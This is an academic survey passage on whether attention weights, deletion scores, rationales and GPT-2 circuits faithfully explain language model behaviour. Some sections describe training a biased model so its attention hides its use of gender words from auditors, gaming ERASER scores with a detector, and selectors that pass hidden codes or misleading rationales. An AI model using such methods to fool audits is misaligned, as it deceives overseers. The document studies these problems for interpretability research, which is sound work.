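In the third test, they took the weights from the trained BiLSTM model and imposed them on a simpler network that sees each word on its own. The simpler network did better with these weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. This suggests that the weights were not arbitrary, since arbitrary weights should be no use to another model.

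The last test was a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to give the same predictions as the original while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. It worked, although the weights were less extreme than those from the search. On all four remaining datasets, they obtained models with an average divergence above 0.4 and F1 scores on a par with the original. But when they imposed such a model's weights on the simpler network, they were usually poor guides:

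| Weights imposed on the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter took this to mean that ordinary training gives attention weights real information about the words, which the adversarial weights lack. That seems right, and it refutes the idea that attention weights are arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful. Weights can help another network because they pick out words that are informative about the task, even if the first model did not base its answer on those words. The adversarial model also made accurate predictions with weights that are useless as a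 guide to the words, so its weights did not show what its predictions were based on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded much of this. They wrote that their results should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention, and advised researchers to run the tests on their own model and task.

### Models that hide what they use

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) noted that other researchers had checked classifiers for gender bias by looking at the attention weights on words such as "he" and "she". They asked whether a developer could get a biased model to pass that check.

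Pruthi and colleagues listed forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to training, −λ log(1 − A), where A is the total attention on the forbidden words and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero when A is zero and grows without limit as A approaches 1. One task was to identify surgeons among physicians from their biographies, using data the researchers had skewed so that gender helped. An ordinary BiLSTM model got 96.4 per cent right and put half of its attention on gender words. With the penalty, the attention on those words fell to 0.08 per cent and accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. A model given biographies without the gender words reached only 93.3 per cent, so the penalised model must still have been using them.

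The result was starker on a task in which pronouns alone determined the label. Attention on the pronouns fell from 96.8 per cent to almost nothing, but the model still classified every biography correctly. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, the model still got over 99 per cent right, because the encoder had copied the pronouns' information into neighbouring vectors. A model without an encoder could not do this and instead made the pronouns' vectors longer, since a weight of 0.01 on a value of 300 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a value of 3.

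The method did not always work. On film reviews padded with irrelevant sentences from Wikipedia, the smaller models lost much of their accuracy, though BERT did not.

Pruthi and colleagues also showed the heat maps for the surgeon task to three graduate students. The students thought that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's, yet they rated the manipulated model's heat maps almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, against 3.00). Three people is a tiny sample, but the accuracy figures are enough to support the main point. A working model actually computed these weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to Jain and Wallace doesn't apply. The experiment means that an auditor can't rely on attention without knowing how the developer trained the model, though it doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading weights.

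Low human trust is also an unreliable sign that an explanation is unfaithful. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied people on tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance, and concluded that attention was still unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance. This finding is about users, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's rule it has no bearing on faithfulness.

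### Why use attention at all?

Most papers in the dispute tried to establish which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually for a model developer. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought that both sides had failed to ask why anyone should use attention for this when other methods, such as gradients, integrated gradients and leaving words out, were designed for it. These methods usually take account of the whole calculation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. Attention is easy to extract, but so is a gradient, which takes one line of code. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers evaluated attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves.

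Bastings and Filippova's argument about attention is hard to answer. Even in translation, where attention had the strongest case as an explanation, they cited work in which gradient-type methods matched words with their translations more accurately. But their argument doesn't show that the alternatives are faithful, and they didn't endorse a particular one. They acknowledged the familiar problems with off-distribution inputs and with giving each word a separate score. They also thought it worthwhile to study what attention does inside a model.

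The choice of tasks also drew criticism. Vashishth and colleagues had found that random attention weights hardly affect text classification, while equal weights badly damage translation. Most of the dispute had therefore focused on tasks where attention matters least. Pruthi and colleagues partly addressed this by testing an English-to-German translation model. When they reduced its attention on the matching source words from 20.6 to 7.0 per cent, its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell only from 24.4 to 23.7.

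### Must a faithful explanation be the only one?

Jain and Wallace's argument about "waste" and "was" assumes that a prediction can have only one faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected the demand for a single explanation when explanations only need to be plausible. They accepted that it made some sense for faithful explanations, because if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, the weights don't show how it gets from the words to the answer.

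Whether the heat map is faithful depends on what readers take it to show. If they take it as a record of one step of the calculation, it is exactly right, and the other weights are irrelevant because the model never computed them. If they take it to show that "waste" was enough for a negative answer, that can be true even if another word was also enough. If they take it to show that the answer depended on the weight given to "waste", the experiment refutes it. The answer may still have depended on the word itself, since the encoder could have copied its meaning into the vector for "was". Testing this would require removing the word from the review and running the whole model again.

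Jain and Wallace saw part of this difficulty. They acknowledged that attention might supply sufficient but not exhaustive reasons, and replied that the model should then highlight all of them. Demanding completeness in this way is more reasonable than demanding uniqueness. Two faithful explanations of the same output can differ, as later work on circuits showed formally, but they can't contradict each other. Attention heat maps are such vague explanations that it is hard to tell whether two of them contradict each other.

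### Agreement between methods

Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradients drew less criticism at first, and other researchers adopted it. Some changed how they trained attention and cited a higher correlation with integrated gradients as evidence that the weights were now more faithful. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) examined whether such agreement is a good test of faithfulness. They compared attention with five established methods, including integrated gradients and LIME, which deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. They used a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five datasets.

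The established methods did not agree with each other either. Their average τ, excluding pairs that are variants of the same algorithm, was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. On short film reviews, the τ between Integrated Gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, was 0.87 with the BiLSTM and 0.05 with DistilBERT. Attention's average agreement with the five methods on DistilBERT was low, at 0.17, but higher than their agreement with one another. By Jain and Wallace's criterion, attention would look no worse on DistilBERT than the methods they had used to criticise it.

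Neely and colleagues argue that grading a method by its agreement with established ones assumes that there is an ideal ranking and that the established methods approach it. If that were so, at most one of their five methods could be close to the ideal on DistilBERT. They think it more likely that the assumption is false. A ranking of words captures so little of a model's behaviour that many rankings may be equally faithful. For instance, when two words together make a contradiction, it is unclear which should come first. They conclude that, without a known correct ranking, a correlation only shows whether two rankings are similar.

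This is a good reason to stop using agreement to judge explanations. The methods could still all be bad, since that would also produce low agreement. The evidence against attention from Serrano and Smith and from Pruthi and colleagues also still stands, because they didn't rely on agreement. They changed something and measured the effect on the model. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) took a similar approach, judging attention by how often deleting the top-ranked word changed the prediction and by how many words had to be deleted to change it.

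### Attention in transformers

Researchers did not settle the dispute. In 2020 Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace together published *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, which turned from interpreting ordinary attention to designing models whose explanations would be faithful from the start. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advised extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon.

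By then most researchers worked with transformers, the design behind BERT and today's large language models. A transformer has many attention components, called heads, arranged in layers. Each head computes its own weights between every pair of positions, so there is no longer a single list of weights to display. Someone who wants one score per word has to combine the weights from different heads, and averaging them can give very different scores from taking the largest.

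Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, mathematically analyzed a transformer with one layer. With one head, each word's contribution to the output is its attention weight multiplied by a number that depends on the word's vector and the final layer. In the example at the start of this section, "wonderful" contributes 0.67 × 3. If the number were −3, the word would count against a positive answer, and if it were 0, the word would contribute nothing, but its attention weight would still be 0.67. They proved that gradient and LIME explanations both take this number into account, and they sided with Bastings and Filippova. Their proofs don't cover deeper networks, where information from different words also mixes between layers.

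Many researchers now study what individual heads do and test their ideas by intervening. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied articles, prepositions and punctuation this way in language models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. Inserting commas at clause boundaries improved the models' predictions, which suggests that these small words matter. Dangal and Shakya then directly raised the attention on such words by 16 to 24 per cent. Two models showed no benefit, a third showed signs of harm, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the fourth. They infer that the words matter because of the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive. The evidence is somewhat thin, because they confirmed the increase only for words five positions back but looked for benefits at distances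 of 40 to 90. If they are right, the finding affects systems that save memory on long texts by discarding the words with the least attention, because those systems are built on the assumption that attention tracks importance.

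## Deleting words to test an explanation

The experiments that most weakened the case for attention as an explanation changed something in the model and measured the effect on its answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark formally published in 2020, turned this approach into two scores. Both are computed by deleting words from a text, and researchers still use them.

ERASER combines seven datasets, whose average text length ranges from 16 to nearly 4,800 words or word pieces. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against source texts, and finding out from clinical trial reports whether a treatment had an effect. In every dataset, people had marked the words or sentences that supported the right answer. Comparing a model's rationale with these markings measures plausibility, so DeYoung and colleagues needed a different way to measure faithfulness.

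### The two formulas

Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class when it reads the whole text x, and let R be the rationale. The class stays the same throughout, even if the model would choose another one after the deletion. The scores are:

- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone), where lower is better
- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where higher is better

In the film review from earlier, the only informative words are "great" and "love". Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if it sees either word and 0.5 if it sees neither. A rationale that names only "great" has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is a perfect score. Because "love" remains after "great" is deleted, the rationale's comprehensiveness is also 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the same score that a word the model ignored would get.

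Suppose a second model gives 0.9 when both words are present and 0.5 otherwise. The same rationale scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on both measures. That is the best comprehensiveness possible here, but the sufficiency is as bad as an empty rationale's.

| Model | Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | "great" | 0 | 0 |
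| Both words are necessary | "great" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Either word is enough | "great", "love" | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both words are necessary | "great", "love" | 0 | 0.4 |

An explanation that names both words gets the best possible scores for either model. Because the scores are identical, they can't be used to tell the model that needs both words from the model that needs only one.

The two measures can also disagree about which rationale better explains a single model. In the proof by Shanklin and colleagues, a model has four input features and each rationale names two of them. One rationale scores 0.65 on sufficiency and 0.75 on comprehensiveness, and another scores 0.70 and 0.95. The first is better on sufficiency, where lower scores are better, and the second is better on comprehensiveness, where higher scores are better. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the disagreement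 doesn't depend on erratic behaviour.

### Scoring heat maps

A heat map gives every word a score but doesn't show where the rationale ends. DeYoung and colleagues cut the rationale off at the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. In a second version, they took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words and averaged the results.

They used the averaged version to compare attention, gradients, LIME and random scores. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. LIME came first on six of the seven datasets. Attention agreed best with the human rationales on five of the seven, which fits the suspicion that it is more plausible than faithful. On one dataset of short sentence pairs, attention had worse sufficiency than random scores, at 0.583 against 0.487.

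LIME's success is less impressive than it looks because LIME also works by deleting words, so a deletion test measures much the same thing. DeYoung and colleagues were modest about their scores, calling the measurement of faithfulness "an open question" and saying they preferred a "results board" to a leaderboard.

### Broken inputs and retraining

The main objection to both scores is that deleting words produces inputs unlike the model's training data, such as a review consisting only of "great love".

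Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had already shown how large this effect can be for images. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent on the original photographs to 0.5 per cent on the altered ones. But a new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the useful information had survived, so the first classifier had failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike its training data.

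Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher uses a heat-map method to rank the pixels of every image, replaces the highest-ranked ones in both the training and the test images, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the method found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. They ran the test on three photograph collections, replacing up to 90 per cent of the pixels and training five networks each time.

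The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all appeared to work without retraining, but with retraining they did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal. Two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. The first averages the squared scores from the noisy copies, and the second takes the variance of the scores.

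### What retraining measures

ROAR has a serious flaw of its own because it tests a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't cover cases where accuracy stays up. Suppose a model judges reviews only by the word "great", and an explanation correctly says so. If a researcher deletes "great" from every review and retrains, the new model can learn to use "love" instead. Its accuracy hardly changes, so the correct explanation scores poorly under ROAR.

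Hooker and colleagues knew that such redundancy could hide an effect and recommended testing several levels of removal. But their artificial example in support of retraining shows how serious the problem is. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the label, and ranked those four last. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed the other twelve. With retraining, it held up until all twelve were gone. They concluded that only ROAR had detected the bad ranking.

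However, all 16 features in this example share a source of noise. The best linear model uses the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. So the original model did depend on those 12 features, and the test without retraining correctly measured that dependence. ROAR instead correctly measured which features carry information in the data.

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a heat map outlines a bird, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognize.

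Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that a method can improve its ROAR score by discarding information about the model. They blurred finished heat maps. This can't add information about how the network works, because the blur used only the map, not the network or the image. Yet in 76 of 81 comparisons, a common type of blur lowered the retrained network's accuracy, which improves the ROAR score. On ROAD, a later variant of the test, the blur improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

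The shape of the removed region seems to affect how well a retrained network does. Song and colleagues randomly removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs. A retrained network still got 71 per cent right when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28 per cent when they removed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large one. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

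Retraining works better when it is done before anyone relies on the model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on texts with some of the words masked, so that masked text is no longer unusual for it. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets. If the developer then deploys this version, the deletion test is run on the model that people use. This answers the off-distribution objection for new models, but not for an auditor who has to explain a model that someone else has already trained. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning, but as part of the evaluation, so it still relies on the fine-tuned copy resembling the original.

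### Better scores for the same explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited the off-distribution problem to raise ERASER scores without improving any explanation. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

They began with a model and an explanation method, then trained a second network, the detector, to distinguish whole texts from rationales (the words the method marked as most important) and from texts with their rationales removed. This is easy because the three kinds of text look quite different. If the detector classified the input as a whole text, the system returned the original model's usual output. If the input was classified as a rationale alone, the system reported complete confidence in the predicted class, and if it was classified as a text without its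 rationale, the system reported no confidence in that class.

On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. The random words now scored higher than LIME had with the unmodified model (0.38). But the system's accuracy and its explanations of whole reviews did not change.

Sufficiency improved less, and in a few cases it got slightly worse. There was little room for improvement on film reviews, because the original model was already 85.8 per cent confident on average when it saw only the rationale. The results were more dramatic on a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, where comprehensiveness minus sufficiency rose from 0.16 to 1.00 with LIME. That is the maximum, because if a model's confidence in its answer is c, comprehensiveness can't exceed c and sufficiency can't fall below c − 1.

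Hsia and colleagues concluded that the scores are unsuitable as benchmarks, because trying to do well on a good benchmark should bring real progress. This conclusion holds when a developer controls the model and wants a high score. But the trick always requires changing the model, so it is weaker evidence against using the scores to compare explanation methods on one fixed model that nobody has tuned for the test.

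Comparing scores between models can mislead even if nobody cheats. If a model gives its prediction a probability of 0.6 with the important words and 0.5 without them, even a good explanation can't score above 0.1 on comprehensiveness. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) makes this point about averaged scores and warns that many influential studies have drawn conclusions from such comparisons. It proposes rescaling each score by the highest and lowest values possible for the model, which takes a lot of computation.

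### Choosing what to put in the gap

Even on one model, the result can depend on how the researcher removes a feature, for example by deleting a word, masking it or replacing it with something neutral. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), which examines this problem in images, cites a study in which the ranking of six heat-map methods changed with the choice of replacement. This is a more serious problem than the differences between models, because the other criticisms had least affected the use of deletion tests to rank methods on one model.

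The problem also arises in tests on large language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses both ERASER scores on six of these models and advises comparing results only when the researchers removed words in the same way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that the test can remove different amounts of information for two heat maps, depending on how their scores are spread. The heat map that leads to more removal may seem to have found more important words, so the paper corrects for the expected loss.

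Some researchers now design explanation methods to score well on deletion tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) ranks image features to score well when a program removes or restores them in order. It reports results for two kinds of replacement because the choice of replacement affects the scores. Such a method finds features that matter under a particular kind of deletion, which may be useful, but a high score on the same test is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

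### Models that see only the rationale

Another way to avoid these difficulties is the two-part design mentioned earlier, in which a predictor receives only the words that a selector picks. Lei and colleagues introduced this design in 2016 and trained the two networks together. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* introduced a later version, FRESH, which trains them separately.

DeYoung and colleagues considered these models "inherently faithful" and compared their rationales only with human ones, without calculating sufficiency or comprehensiveness. The design usually lowers accuracy somewhat. According to figures that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, three such systems made 13 to 22 per cent more errors on long film reviews than similar models that read the whole text.

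Jacovi and Goldberg object that the selector, which reads the whole text, may decide on the answer and signal it to the predictor. Besides the film reviews, they tested news articles on four topics, where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Their classifier used the positions of the selected words to recover the decisions of three systems 41, 42 and 35 per cent of the time.

The selected words can also form a code that no reader would notice, such as commas for one class and full stops for another. Jacovi and Goldberg tested for this by counting punctuation marks and capital letters in the selected text and measuring its length. On long film reviews, these measures predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' system 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 per cent when taken from whole reviews. The difference is small and doesn't prove that the predictor used the code.

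A selector could mislead people without any code. Suppose a reviewer likes a film about the history of Iran and is disappointed only that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but its developers also trained it to imitate human rationales, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It decides on "negative" because of "Iran" and passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor receives "disappointed" only when the selector has already decided on "negative", so it learns to trust the word completely. The explanation is faithful by the usual definition, but anyone who reads it will think the model made an innocent mistake about "disappointed".

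Jethani and colleagues proposed a check for hidden codes, called EVAL-X. They trained an independent network on texts with random words missing and tested whether it could find the right answer from the rationale alone. The network should fail if the rationale is in code. Hsia and colleagues passed the check with a method that used only the model's answer to pick the words in each film review most typical of that answer in the training data. The independent network was right 83.7 per cent of the time with ten of these words and 92.4 per cent with 100, almost the same as the original model's 92.5 per cent. The words look like good reasons, but the method had no information about how the model reached its answer.

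### What readers take a rationale to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that the usual definition of faithfulness leaves out what people assume when they see a rationale. Readers might take the words for a summary of the text made before any decision, or for evidence supporting a decision the model had already made. Jacovi and Goldberg call such assumptions social attribution, and want explanations to be faithful to the process readers have in mind. Training both a selector and a predictor on the final task can't guarantee that either assumption is true.

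In Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative, predict-select-verify, the predictor first reads the whole text and decides. The selector then picks out some words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer when it sees only those words. Because the predictor has already decided from the whole text, the selector can't influence the decision and no accuracy is lost. The predictor must also handle fragments, so they train it on texts with random words selected as well.

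This is an improvement, but the check is essentially the sufficiency test with a passing threshold, and it can also miss words that influenced the decision. If the predictor calls the review negative because of "Iran", the selector can still offer "disappointed", which passes if the predictor also classifies that word on its own as negative. Jacovi and Goldberg promise only that the selected words support the decision, not that they include everything behind it. To discover the role of "Iran", someone would have to replace it with, say, "Hawaii" in the full review, which would also leave an ordinary sentence for the model to read.

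## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) swapped activations inside GPT-2 to find which components make it predict "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit formed by these components became the most studied in any language model, and later researchers used it to argue about what makes a circuit faithful and whether a model has only one circuit for a given task.

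### How the circuit finds the name

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name, before softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

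A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that occurs twice and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 does much the same. They worked backwards from the output, using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but for one head at a time they sent the output the activation that the head had produced on the same sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head contributed directly to the answer. They then looked for the earlier heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

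- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the position after it.
- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position.
- Induction heads do the same job by a longer route, using the information that the previous-token heads copied.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
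- Three name-mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" as a result, and copy that name to the output.
- Two negative name-mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this limits the cost of confident mistakes.
- Eight backup name-mover heads take over the copying if a researcher disables the ordinary name movers.

Wang and colleagues also tested what individual heads do. For the name movers, they took the model's early vector for a name, applied a head's weights to it and converted the result into word scores. The name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

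The researchers were surprised to find the backup heads. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so may encourage redundancy.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one about John's gift. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

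### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by disabling all the attention heads outside it. They used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over other sentences. Here, those sentences came from the same template but had three unrelated names, so the average still indicates that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name. They left the MLPs, the model's other main components, running. The model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled, so the circuit is only part of the calculation.

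They set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. The circuit's average logit difference was 3.10 against the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87 per cent.
- Completeness: the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. If K is any set of heads in the circuit, the circuit without K should perform about as well as the model without K.
- Minimality: the circuit includes nothing irrelevant. For every head, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. Every head passed, though for some the effect was only about 1 per cent of the model's logit difference.

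"Faithfulness" here means roughly what rationale research calls sufficiency, so a faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model does. Wang and colleagues gave the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough on its own, much like the nodes A and B described earlier. If an explanation names only one of them, the completeness test would show that it is incomplete, because removing that circuit from both the explanation and the model leaves nothing in the explanation, while the model still works.

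With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets K, so they tried only some of them. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences between the circuit and the model. But when they searched for the worst case by adding heads one at a time, they found a set for which the two differed by 3.09, almost as much as the model's original logit difference. They reported that the circuit therefore failed the hardest completeness test.

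*Interpretability in the Wild* also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be the better explanation, even though it is less complete.

Few other circuits have done well on strict tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested whether published circuits preserve performance, whether removing them reduces performance, and whether they contain no unnecessary parts (minimality). An induction circuit, which continues A B C A B with C, passed two of the three idealised tests. A circuit for completing documentation in computer code passed the minimality test.

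### How the ablation changes the score

The 87 per cent figure also depends on how the researchers disabled the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices in such a test, including what to disable, what to replace it with and at which word positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

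Miller and colleagues then varied the ablation method used to test the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Scores fell when they ablated heads at every position, and also when they replaced each head's activation with one from a single other sentence instead of an average.

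The score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a substantially higher score. Scores for single sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

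Miller and colleagues argued that part of this variation is legitimate because the ablation helps to define the task. They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler, not from training, so they knew its algorithm. At each position, it calculates the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection doesn't seem to belong to the circuit, but replacing it with zeros breaks the calculation, so the connection does belong. Earlier work had tested three automatic discovery methods on this model and concluded that they missed part of the true circuit. All three found it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit with the same ablation that the methods used.

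For GPT-2, a circuit found with zero ablation would include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name, whereas one found with mean ablation would include only the mechanism that selects which name. The two circuits would then explain different things, and both could be right. This is a good defence of some of the disagreement, but not of the part about the order of averaging, which has nothing to do with the model's task.

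The choice of ablation can even determine whether a group of components seems to be related to the content of a question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed regardless of the question, which the comparison with random neurons would not have revealed.

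A circuit's score also depends on the sentences used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for indirect-object circuits in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. A circuit found on sentences that begin like "When Mary and John" scored 0.87 on such sentences but 0.54 when the names came in the opposite order. A circuit found on the opposite order scored well on both. A different discovery method, run on the "When Mary and John" sentences, found a circuit that scored 0.86 on the opposite order.

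### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The disagreement so far could come from careless choices, which stricter criteria might prevent. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether several explanations would pass the field's own criteria even if researchers applied them perfectly, which would make the problem one of identifiability.

Researchers trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This can be done with simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A mechanistic explanation has to specify which steps the network uses and where they take place.

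The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so Méloux and colleagues could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations altogether.

They also tried the opposite strategy of starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. An algorithm passes if changing one of its intermediate values always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. They tested only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, at a total of 159 different locations in the network.

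As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem, and Méloux and colleagues doubted that one extra node was a good reason to reject a completely different account.

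Méloux and colleagues acknowledged that these networks are very different from language models. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the random noise they added, so a wrong explanation can easily fit all the data. A language model has to handle many more inputs, which should rule out more explanations. The number of explanations did fall when they trained a network on several logical functions at once, though it levelled off after four. But a language model also has far more components, and so far more candidate circuits. They argued that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. They also tested a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

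They replied pragmatically that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. They noted that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter had defended attention in a similar way, and researchers have also used this reply in a dispute about patching subspaces.

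The reply is convincing when someone can check the predictions that matter. It is weaker for a safety case, where people want to know how a model will behave on inputs they haven't tried. The two formulations of mechanics always make the same predictions, but two circuits that fit the same test sentences may predict different outputs for a new sentence.

### Several circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2 itself. They trained a program to select connections that could do the indirect-object task with all the other connections set to zero. They ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, about 4 per cent of the model each, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections found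 in at least one of them.

Chen and colleagues believe that several mechanisms support the task in normal operation. They distinguished these from the backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. They concluded that a researcher who finds a circuit should not call it the only mechanism, but they did not conclude that circuit discovery is worthless.

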